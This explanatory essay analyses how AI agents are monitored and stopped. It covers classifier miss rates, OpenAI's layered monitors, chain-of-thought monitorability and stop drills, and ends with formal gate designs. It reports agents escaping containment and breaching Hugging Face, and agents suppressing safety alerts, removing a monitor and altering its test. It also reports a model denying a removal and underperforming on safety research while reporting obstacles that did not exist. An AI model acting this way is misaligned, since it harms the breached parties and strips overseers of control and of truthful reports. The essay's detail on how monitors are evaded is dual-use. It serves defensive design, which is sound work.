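| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers would have stopped only 6 of them, so having a person approve requests this way adds very little protection on top of auto mode. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

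The testers had less reason to be careful than people usually do, because the code wasn't theirs. Knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful, though they didn't know which behavior the researchers were measuring. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment hardly tested the classifier's weakness with consent. It shows that auto mode does better than people who click through dozens of requests, but not how it compares with an engineer who reviews one important change to a production system. Anthropic still recommends that people review such changes themselves.

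Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference supports the experiment but is weaker evidence, because people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The study also covered only flagged sessions, so it can't show how many harmful sessions the safety systems missed.

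### What has changed since the spring

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that from version 2.1.283 onward, new interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

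The classifier now receives some facts it used to lack. Auto mode checks whether a location is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The classifier also receives a summary of any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Anthropic also added a group of actions, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, so it doesn't have to judge consent in some of the most harmful cases.

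Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo repeated the test. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Testing on secret attacks gives better evidence of improvement than testing on familiar ones, but Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary work.

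Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch, and the test provides little evidence about its miss rate.

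In the same test, attacks on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time in a mode that reviews actions automatically. The review mode thus prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version of this mode.

The gap for project files remains. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), a study of approval systems for programming agents, used version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, in which file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier. The 17% and 81% figures predate the August improvements, and Anthropic's August article gives no new result for overeager actions, so the current miss rate on those actions may be lower than 17%.

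### Rare harms and repeated attempts

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to far more actions than the miss rate does. Suppose an agent takes a million actions and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. There are then 100 unsafe actions and 999,900 safe ones. With Anthropic's March figures, the results are approximately these:

| | False alarms | Unsafe actions caught | Unsafe actions missed |
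|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 85,000 | 93 | 7 |
| Quick and careful checks together | 4,000 | 83 | 17 |

With both checks, only about 2% of the alarms are genuine, because safe actions outnumber unsafe ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms. If 1 action in 100 were unsafe, the same classifier would produce about 8,300 genuine alarms and just under 4,000 false ones, so about two-thirds would be genuine. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, since a monitor that allowed every action would be right 99.99% of the time.

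Whether 4,000 false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm does little harm. If a person had to spend five minutes on each alarm, they would take about 340 hours in total, and that person would probably soon be as inattentive as the testers. The careful check avoids 81,000 false alarms but misses 10 more unsafe actions. That tradeoff is sensible for ordinary programming but might not be if a single missed action could destroy a company's records.

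The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts. If a monitor has an 83% chance of catching each unsafe action, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. If the agent makes its attempts one after another and auto mode stops it after three blocks in a row, that chance falls to 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The classifier may always miss 17% of the kinds of unsafe action and always catch the rest. Five attempts of the same kind would then have a 17% chance of success, the same as one attempt, while five attempts of different kinds would have a chance closer to 61%. A monitor's miss rate for single actions is therefore a poor estimate of the risk from an agent that tries another route after each refusal.

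### OpenAI's layers of monitoring

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Codex, watches its own agents with several monitors in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes the system, which the company had expanded after some of its agents broke out of a test environment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarizes the four layers:

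1. *Activation probes* are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the numbers inside a model as it works. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in a sandbox to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses one investigator for security incidents and another for behavior that deserves further research.
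4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

This arrangement saves computing power because only suspicious cases reach the layers that use the most. Internal Codex traffic and the training of OpenAI's most advanced models are exceptions and go directly to the language-model reviewer.

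Each extra layer removes false alarms but can also dismiss a genuine case, as the careful check does in auto mode. If each of four layers independently passed on 95% of genuine cases, only 81% would reach a person. OpenAI's figures aren't public, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company's post gives no detection rates. The post does report that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's larger models, caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other models, partly because OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind.

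### What a random sample can reveal

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown kinds of misbehavior.

Suppose the probes pass a million conversations, and 200 of these contain a failure that the probes can't detect. A 5% sample will include about 10 of them. If the reviewer recognizes 8, the developers can multiply by 20 and estimate that the probes missed at least 160. Without a sample, they would have no estimate, because nobody reviews the conversations a monitor doesn't flag. The developers can then train the probes on the failures the reviewer found.

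The sample is much less useful for rare failures. A failure that happens only once has a 5% chance of being in the sample. It has to happen 14 times before the chance of sampling at least one instance passes 50%, and 59 times before that chance reaches 95%. This is far too late for a failure that does great harm the first time.

The reviewer must also recognize the failure when it appears in the sample, which can be hard. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report about GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the model was doing strangely poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary preparations, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's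 monitors didn't flag the behavior as misalignment.

The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. It completed about 10% of the required items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model may have treated the tasks as suspicious and done less of the work instead of openly refusing.

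A monitor that reads one session can't easily detect this, because poor work in a single session looks like an ordinary mistake. The evidence is how the model would have done with a different description, which no single trace includes. Reviewing a larger random sample wouldn't have helped much, since each session would have been just as hard to judge. People found the problem because the results were worse than they expected.

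Another approach to unknown failures, used by OpenAI, relies on users' reactions. A language model searches real conversations for signs, including unconscious ones, that the user was unhappy with the outcome, then tries to identify what went wrong. This requires no list of failures, but it can detect a failure only after it has happened, and only if the harm affects the user in a way that shows in the conversation.

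### How much the monitors cover

A monitor catches an unsafe action only if it both receives the action and recognizes it. If unsafe actions are spread evenly over the traffic, the share it catches is

coverage × detection rate.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators working inside AI companies test these two factors separately. In AmPermBench, the coverage of unsafe actions was about 64% and the detection rate about 30%, which gives the 19% that the classifier blocked.

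METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring with Redwood Research between July 21 and August 11, 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If unsafe actions were spread evenly across that traffic, a monitor that recognized every unsafe action it received would still have missed about 6% to 25% of the total. The share missed could be higher if agents wanted to avoid notice, because they would try to act where they weren't monitored.

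OpenAI's monitor may have failed to examine about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to cover between May and July because it skipped one type of event, Diario TI reports. The researchers also found several weaknesses that would, in principle, have let an agent avoid monitoring.

The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and the test covered the system before the expansion described in October. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR hasn't evaluated the fixes. The findings still show that a high detection rate on test cases isn't enough, because a test that feeds recorded misbehavior directly to a monitor can't reveal that some real traffic never reaches it.

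### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this *chain of thought* can show what an agent intends. OpenAI's reviewer reads the chain of thought, while auto mode's classifier is designed not to. Anthropic considers the two methods complementary. Judging actions can catch a harmful command that follows innocent-looking reasoning, and reading the reasoning can catch a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command.

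The second kind of monitor works only if the model writes down the relevant thoughts. OpenAI uses *monitorability* to mean how well a monitor can detect misbehavior this way. It tests this by having a monitor try to detect a model's misbehavior from the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. It also measures *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. A model with little control over its reasoning probably can't hide much in it.

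In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had low controllability, meaning they were poor at following instructions to control their reasoning, which is good for monitoring. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra was much more controllable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the results from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

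The same system card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. For most output lengths, even monitors that received both reasoning and actions did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol. In some tests, Astra wrote less when it was doing something wrong and knew that a monitor was reading. OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not reliably detect the model secretly holding back its abilities in a test.

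Other results are more reassuring. Monitors that looked only at actions worked better with Astra than with earlier models. OpenAI found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning in text about something else, so the danger may be limited to tasks that require little written reasoning. Most of the worrying results also came from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. These tests measure whether the model can avoid detection, and are weaker evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

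The limit to tasks that need little reasoning is becoming less reassuring, because models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve roughly 30-minute mathematical problems without a chain of thought, although some of the test problems may have been in its training data. *Astra is hard to monitor* also argues that a model can use written reasoning for the innocent parts of a harmful plan. For example, an agent planning a theft could work out delivery times in writing without writing down why it needs them.

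OpenAI attributed Astra's decline mainly to greater intelligence, while *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop was too large for intelligence alone to explain. OpenAI's later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), gives both views some support. It found that models better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, but so can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

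Monitoring can make the problem worse. A model penalized in training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, an effect OpenAI has observed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags something during training. This preserves the evidence the monitor relies on, but the model still receives rewards for the behavior the monitor caught.

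## What has to happen between an alarm and a safe stop?

An alarm doesn't prevent anything by itself. Unless the monitor is a gate, preventing harm depends on a chain of five links:

1. The monitor covers the activity.
2. The alarm sounds in time.
3. A person or a program decides to act.
4. The stop works.
5. The stopped state is safe.

Suppose a monitor covers an agent's activity and sounds the alarm in time for 95% of unsafe actions. People decide to act on 90% of those alarms, the stop works in 90% of the cases where they do, and the system is safe after 95% of the successful stops. These values are invented. The chance that an unsafe action leads to a safe stop is then

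0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

More than a quarter of the unsafe actions don't end in a safe stop, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. A perfect alarm would raise the share that do to only 77%, compared with 81% for a perfect stop.

Each value is a conditional probability that applies only when the earlier links held. Developers therefore can't test each link separately under good conditions and multiply the results, because trouble at one link can make failure at another more likely. The calculation also leaves out activity that the monitor never receives. METR estimated that monitoring covered 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic. At that coverage, the total would fall to between 55% and 69% if unsafe actions were spread evenly across the traffic.

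OpenAI has published enough about its 2026 incidents to show how each step between an alarm and a safe stop can fail. The incidents involved internal research systems, not customer products.

### Two alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

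| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an evaluation and judge that they don't need to stop it. |
| July 5 | A second alert leads responders to take an internal service offline. |
| July 7 | The evaluations resume. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents breach Hugging Face. |
| July 19 | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluations. |

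Monitoring coverage failed first. OpenAI already had monitors for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what a model's developers intend, but it acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated them on internal use of its most advanced models and on those models' main training runs, which it considered riskier. Broad coverage also requires substantial computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

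Ordinary security tools did raise alerts, including one on June 27, two weeks before the breach. The responders correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a separate internal team had noticed agents communicating in an unauthorized way and reaching the internet a month earlier. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not understand what that communication meant. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

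On July 5 the responders fixed the faults they had found, but the system wasn't safe to restart. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents had regained internet access by July 8.

The July 19 alert came six days after the breach ended, and it concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems rather than the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

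Stopping everything then took much longer than stopping one evaluation. Within hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, but they found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. Reaching a safe state therefore requires ending the run and also finding the other copies, the programs the agents started and the access they gained.

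OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. The activity behind the June 27 alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had put the alert in the most severe category. The company also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

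### What the replay shows

OpenAI later ran its expanded, layered monitoring system on the recorded behavior of the July agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the alarm in that replay sounded about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents.

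A replay can show whether a monitor recognizes a particular sequence of actions and how long it takes. The result is encouraging on both points, because 30 hours is enough time for even a slow response.

A replay can't show what the responders would have done. They had received an alert two weeks before the real breach and decided not to stop the evaluation. A replay also doesn't test whether the stop would work, and recorded agents can't react to an intervention by trying another route.

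The test was also easier than detecting a new kind of incident, because OpenAI had investigated this one in detail and used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognizing the behavior involved. We also can't tell from one recorded incident how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary work. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

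### An early alarm and a late stop

A real escape on September 20 tested more of the steps between an alarm and a stop. An agent in training that was supposed to work without internet access reached a public chatbot. According to the timeline in Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50. The monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Staff stopped the run manually at 12:34.

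An automatic stop should have ended the run much sooner, but it failed. OpenAI acknowledged that this failure caused confusion about whether to halt the run at all. Perhaps people expected serious cases to stop automatically and so assumed that a run still in progress was less serious. Because the failed stop also impaired the decision to halt, treating the two as independent would have made the process from alarm to stop look more reliable than it was.

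Under the 30-minute rule, which OpenAI had announced in August, the run should have stopped by about 10:35. The alert was genuine, so nobody could have shown it to be false. The run continued for about two more hours.

The delay seems to have done little harm. The agent asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. But in July, agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A two-and-a-half-hour delay would have been a large part of that time.

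NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* quotes the two assumptions behind OpenAI's safety argument for this training: that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The September 20 escape disproved only the first, but a later review cast doubt on the second. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitors had not given all of them the expected severity.

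OpenAI also found that it had misinterpreted some alerts. It had treated an agent's failure to obtain the information it wanted as a sign that the agent had not escaped, even when the agent's requests had reached an outside service. Reaching that service was a containment failure whether or not the agent learned anything useful.

Several American politicians want to require off switches for AI systems. Julie Menin, who leads New York's city council, introduced such a proposal on the day OpenAI published its account. Infobae observes that OpenAI already had a switch and that the delay was in deciding to use it. A legal requirement would be more useful if it also set how quickly an organization must act on an alarm and how often it must test the switch.

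### What a 35-second halt changes

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after the September escape and resumed it on October 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines sensibly cover operational practices as well as technical safeguards, since the longest delay on September 20 came after the monitor had raised the alarm.

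OpenAI also rebuilt the environment for training and testing these models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers, which revealed further ways out. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company's most advanced training ran without live internet access, models continually tested the containment, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

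The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. If the reviewer on September 20 had ordered a halt at 10:05, the new system would have stopped the model by 10:06, about 16 minutes after the first outside reply. If the reviewer had stayed unsure until 12:34, the new system would have saved no time.

OpenAI's other targets allow a much longer delay. NDTV Profit reports that the company checks its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn, and is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up worrying activity. Responders then have up to 30 minutes to decide. Together with the halt, this comes to just over an hour and a half:

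| Stage | Longest delay within the targets |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 30 minutes |
| Issuing the alert | 30 minutes |
| Deciding whether it is false | 30 minutes |
| Stopping the model's output | 35 seconds |

The alarm on September 20 came well within these limits, and most real alarms may too. But designers have to plan for the longest delay they accept. A spending agent that uses 5 units a minute would exhaust its budget of 100 in 20 minutes, when the first of these stages might still be under way. Actions that do serious harm that quickly need a gate.

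Stopping the model's output also may not stop everything the agent has started, such as a program or an order with a shop. For the spending agent, a complete stop would mean freezing the card, canceling open orders where possible, and checking whether any shop has stored the card number.

The decision is the slowest of the remaining steps, so OpenAI wants to automate it in severe cases. It is building a system that pages people and ends the evaluation if they don't respond within a short time, and it eventually wants to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Stopping automatically avoids human delay, but it also means stopping for false alarms. If 1 alarm in 50 is genuine, stopping after every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented is more than 49 times the loss from a needless stop. This could easily be true of a research run, which staff can usually resume later, but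 it might not be true of an agent that helps run a hospital, where stopping can itself cause harm.

### Monitors within an agent's reach

All these figures depend on the alarm still working when the agent does something unsafe. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine coding work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* dates the cases to October 3 and October 6.

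In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to prepare some evaluation tasks without posting anything in Slack, a workplace chat program. The agent decided this instruction also covered automatic safety alerts and suppressed them. It told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received an alert. The failure came after coverage and detection, both of which worked.

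In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying existing code and removed a safety monitor, even though another agent had told it never to do so. An automated test should have ensured that the monitor was present, but the agents changed the test too. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, it wrongly said no.

Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages the security team, and neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. It plans to investigate whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to avoid being monitored.

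The answer matters for training future models and for predicting how often this will happen. It matters less for designing the monitor, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction can disable an alarm as completely as one that sabotages it deliberately. Even a monitor that recognizes 99% of unsafe actions won't prevent any of them if the agent switches off the alerts.

A monitor must be out of reach of the system it watches. The agent should have no permission to change the monitor, its settings, its records, the list of people it alerts or the mechanism that stops the run. Security engineers have long required the same of gates. For an office agent with a payment card, the bank or the finance department should control the card's limit and alerts. If both are settings in a spreadsheet the agent edits, it may change them while tidying up.

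Running the monitor as a separate program isn't enough if the agent can still gain control of it. Axios reports that during the summer incident, agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI's technical report therefore recommends several independent controls for each security goal, and assumes that models may attack the controls. It also describes a case where separation worked. Some agents tried to alter records of their actions to deceive the software grading them, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received.

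Separation is harder to maintain when an agent's job includes writing and launching software. OpenAI found several cases in which an agent had launched a program or another agent with monitoring turned off. The monitors still covered the original agent but not what it had launched.

To address this, OpenAI updated Auto-Review, which checks its coding agents' riskier actions, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a documented safety argument about monitoring for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. The second measure may be stronger because Auto-Review has to recognize an attempt to disable monitoring and will sometimes miss one. Software that refuses to run anything unmonitored only has to check whether an approved monitor is present, which is much simpler. But this check must be outside the agents' control,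 unlike the test they changed on October 6.

Suppressed alerts are particularly hard to notice because the absence of alerts looks the same as good behavior. Regular signals, like those from the robot swarm, can reveal that a monitor has gone silent. In the October 3 case, however, the monitor was still running, so a signal confirming only that would have missed the problem. The signal has to travel the whole route a real alert would take, for example as a test alert that a person must acknowledge.

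### Stop drills

Practice is the surest way to find out whether the later steps work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are inactive and can no longer access its systems. It argues that agents should get no access to those systems until they pass the drill.

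A shutdown drill needs to test whether the agent's tools and passwords still work, whatever the agent reports. The agent may ignore an instruction to stop, or it may confirm that it has stopped while software connected to it continues to act.

Drills also need to include groups of agents working together. Homeland Security Newswire cites METR's finding that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the summer incident, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A drill with a single agent would not show whether staff can find and stop hundreds of them, or whether the remaining agents continue the work of those that have stopped.

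A useful drill for the office would begin with a harmless test purchase that should trigger the alarm. The organizers would record when the alert arrived, when someone decided to act and when the last agent lost access to the card. They would then look for open orders and check that the burglar alarm was still paid for. In some drills they should disable the automatic stop beforehand, so that staff have to notice the failure and stop the agents by hand, as OpenAI's staff had to do in September. Some drills should take place at weekends without warning, since September 20 was a Sunday.

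Drills can also replace invented probabilities with measured ones, but this takes many repetitions. To be 95% confident that a stop works at least 90% of the time, an organization needs 29 successful drills in a row under realistic emergency conditions. To be equally confident that it works at least 99% of the time, the organization needs 299. Automated drills of the technical stop could reach that number in a few weeks. Drills that involve people are slower and more disruptive, so the estimate for the human decision will probably remain the least certain in the chain.

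## Can the distinction between proof and detection guide the design of monitoring?

The distinction can guide design if designers apply it to one hazard at a time. A single method rarely suits a whole agent, because the same agent may threaten a budget, which is easy to specify, and a secret, which is not. For each hazard, designers can work through this procedure:

1. Try to describe the unsafe outcome in terms of actions that all pass through a gate. If this works, have the gate enforce the rule, and prove that it does.
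2. If it doesn't, look for a warning sign that leaves more time than the response takes, and for a safe fallback. If both exist, monitor the agent and intervene.
3. If either is missing, remove the capability that makes the harm possible, or keep the action for a person.

A design should rely first on proof of containment, which also covers behavior that nobody expected, and last on human approval, because people tire of giving it, as the testers of Claude Code did.

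The procedure concerns the agent's connections to other systems, not the language model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* explains why this matters for military staff work, where models are purchased components that the vendor updates on its own schedule. The buyer therefore can't retrain the models but can control what they connect to. The same is true for an office that rents its language model.

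Suppose the office agent can exceed its budget, delete shared files, leak a secret in its own words and give subtly bad advice.

### The budget and the shared files

The budget passes the first step because a gate can compare a sum with 100, but some rules about money need more reasoning. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate called the Airlock, which requires the agent to send a proof with every tool call. The Airlock uses an agreed contract and a model of each tool to determine what the agent has to prove. The call runs only if a small proof checker finds the proof correct.

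In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock rejects that call too, without having to recognize the email as an attack.

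With this approach, designers don't have to write a rule that separates every safe purchase from every unsafe one. They state what must remain true, and the agent has to show that each purchase keeps it true. The extra work would be pointless for a simple limit of 100 units.

Shared files are harder because the rule "delete only what the user wants gone" depends on consent, which auto mode's classifier often misjudged. But designers can change the hazard by preventing the agent's account from deleting anything permanently and having its "delete" tool move files to a store that keeps them for 30 days. The unsafe outcome is then the permanent loss of a file within 30 days, which a gate can rule out.

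*Soteria* attaches a contract to each tool, with one condition on the tool's inputs and another on its inputs and results. For the delete tool, the first condition could require the file to be in a folder the store covers, and the second could require the tool to return the location of a complete copy. The designers would also have to cover overwriting, since replacing a spreadsheet with an empty one destroys its contents too. Any script the agent runs has to run under the same restricted account, or it could delete files without calling the tool.

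The agent can still make a file disappear for a while. Detection suits this hazard because a burst of deletions or a colleague's complaint gives a warning, someone can respond within hours, and restoring the file is a safe fallback. But the log has to list the affected files, not just the script that removed them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which replayed recorded attacks on agents, found that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. A file that the payroll software reads every night needs separate treatment, because its absence could do harm before anyone restores it.

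### The secret and the advice

Suppose the agent reads the salary file and tells a recruiter that the director earns about twice as much as her deputy. No gate can contain a list of every such paraphrase. Because sending a message is irreversible, the office has to hold each message until a monitor has read it. Not sending it is usually a safe fallback. But a monitor that is a language model will miss some paraphrases.

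If the office can't accept even one leak, it has to remove a capability. It could use the strict rule from the upload example and forbid all outside messages once the agent has read the salaries. A less restrictive option is to let the agent use a secret without reading it. In the travel example, the Airlock holds the passport, and the agent can ask a tool to send it to the consulate but never receives its contents, so it can't paraphrase them. This works for passports, passwords and card numbers, which an agent only needs to pass on, but not for salaries it has to analyze.

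A skeptic could object that the distinction between proof and detection no longer holds. The message monitor and the budget gate are both monitors that sit in the same place, check each action before it happens, and block some actions. Designers could prove that every message passes through the message monitor, just as they prove that every purchase passes through the budget gate.

The budget claim depends mainly on whether the agent has another way to pay and whether the stated prices are true. The claim about leaks depends mainly on whether the monitor recognizes a paraphrase, which only testing can show. Designers should therefore spend their time looking for unguarded payment routes in the first case and testing the monitor with new paraphrases in the second. A change of language model matters mainly for the claim about leaks, since a cleverer agent may write paraphrases that the monitor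 has never encountered.

The first two steps don't work for bad advice. If the manager asks whether to renew the office lease, the agent's answer might leave out a cheaper option. The advice is only text, nobody can write a rule that identifies it as bad, and the loss may take a year to show. The decision therefore belongs to a person, but approving the agent's recommendation isn't an independent check. The manager could get two quotes before reading the recommendation. She could also limit the agent to work she can verify, such as adding up costs or quoting clauses with page numbers. When little is at stake, as with advice about which pens to buy, she can accept the risk.

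Designers may try to turn this hazard into a formal one. The travel contract does this for hotels by having both parties agree beforehand on a language model and a prompt, and treating the model's rating as the truth. The Airlock can then guarantee that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7. This is useful because the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better score. But the guarantee ensures good hotels only if the model rates them accurately, so the model needs testing like any other monitor.

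### When the world departs from the model

Another objection is that proofs give false comfort, because the world doesn't stay the way the designers described it. Ciliberto and colleagues take this seriously enough to state what their own proof needs before it says anything about the world. Among the assumptions are these:

- *Fidelity*: the recorded state remains a valid description of the world. For a budget, the recorded commitments must never be lower than what the shops actually charge.
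- *Adequacy*: whenever the recorded state satisfies the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties care about.
- *Isolation*: the agent can affect the world only through calls that the gate has approved.

None of these assumptions is about the agent's intentions, so one justification can serve for any agent the office installs later. But any of them can be true on the first day and false a month later, for instance after a shop adds a service charge. The objection therefore holds for a proof that nobody revisits. The remedy is to prove the rule and then monitor the assumptions, which is the strongest way to combine the two methods.

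### How ModelPlex derives a check from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out this combination for machines such as cars, trains and robots. They start with a model of the controller and its physical surroundings, and a proof that the model never becomes unsafe. Their running example is a water tank. Suppose it holds 100 liters, and a controller sets the net inflow f, in liters per second, at least once every 10 seconds. If the current level is x, the proved rule is

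f ≤ (100 − x)/10.

At 96 liters, the controller may choose at most 0.4 liters per second.

The obvious check is whether the level exceeds 100 liters, but by then the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead compares two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the change. It derives the check before the system runs:

1. It writes a logical statement that some run of the model leads from the earlier measurements to the later ones.
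2. A theorem prover simplifies the statement, using the same logic as the safety proof. It replaces the endless loop with a single pass and the equation for the flow with its solution.
3. The prover discards whatever it can show to be always true. The rest depends on the actual measurements, and this becomes the runtime check.

For the tank, the check requires that the chosen flow obeyed the rule, that no more than 10 seconds passed, that the level was never negative, and that

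new level = old level + flow × time.

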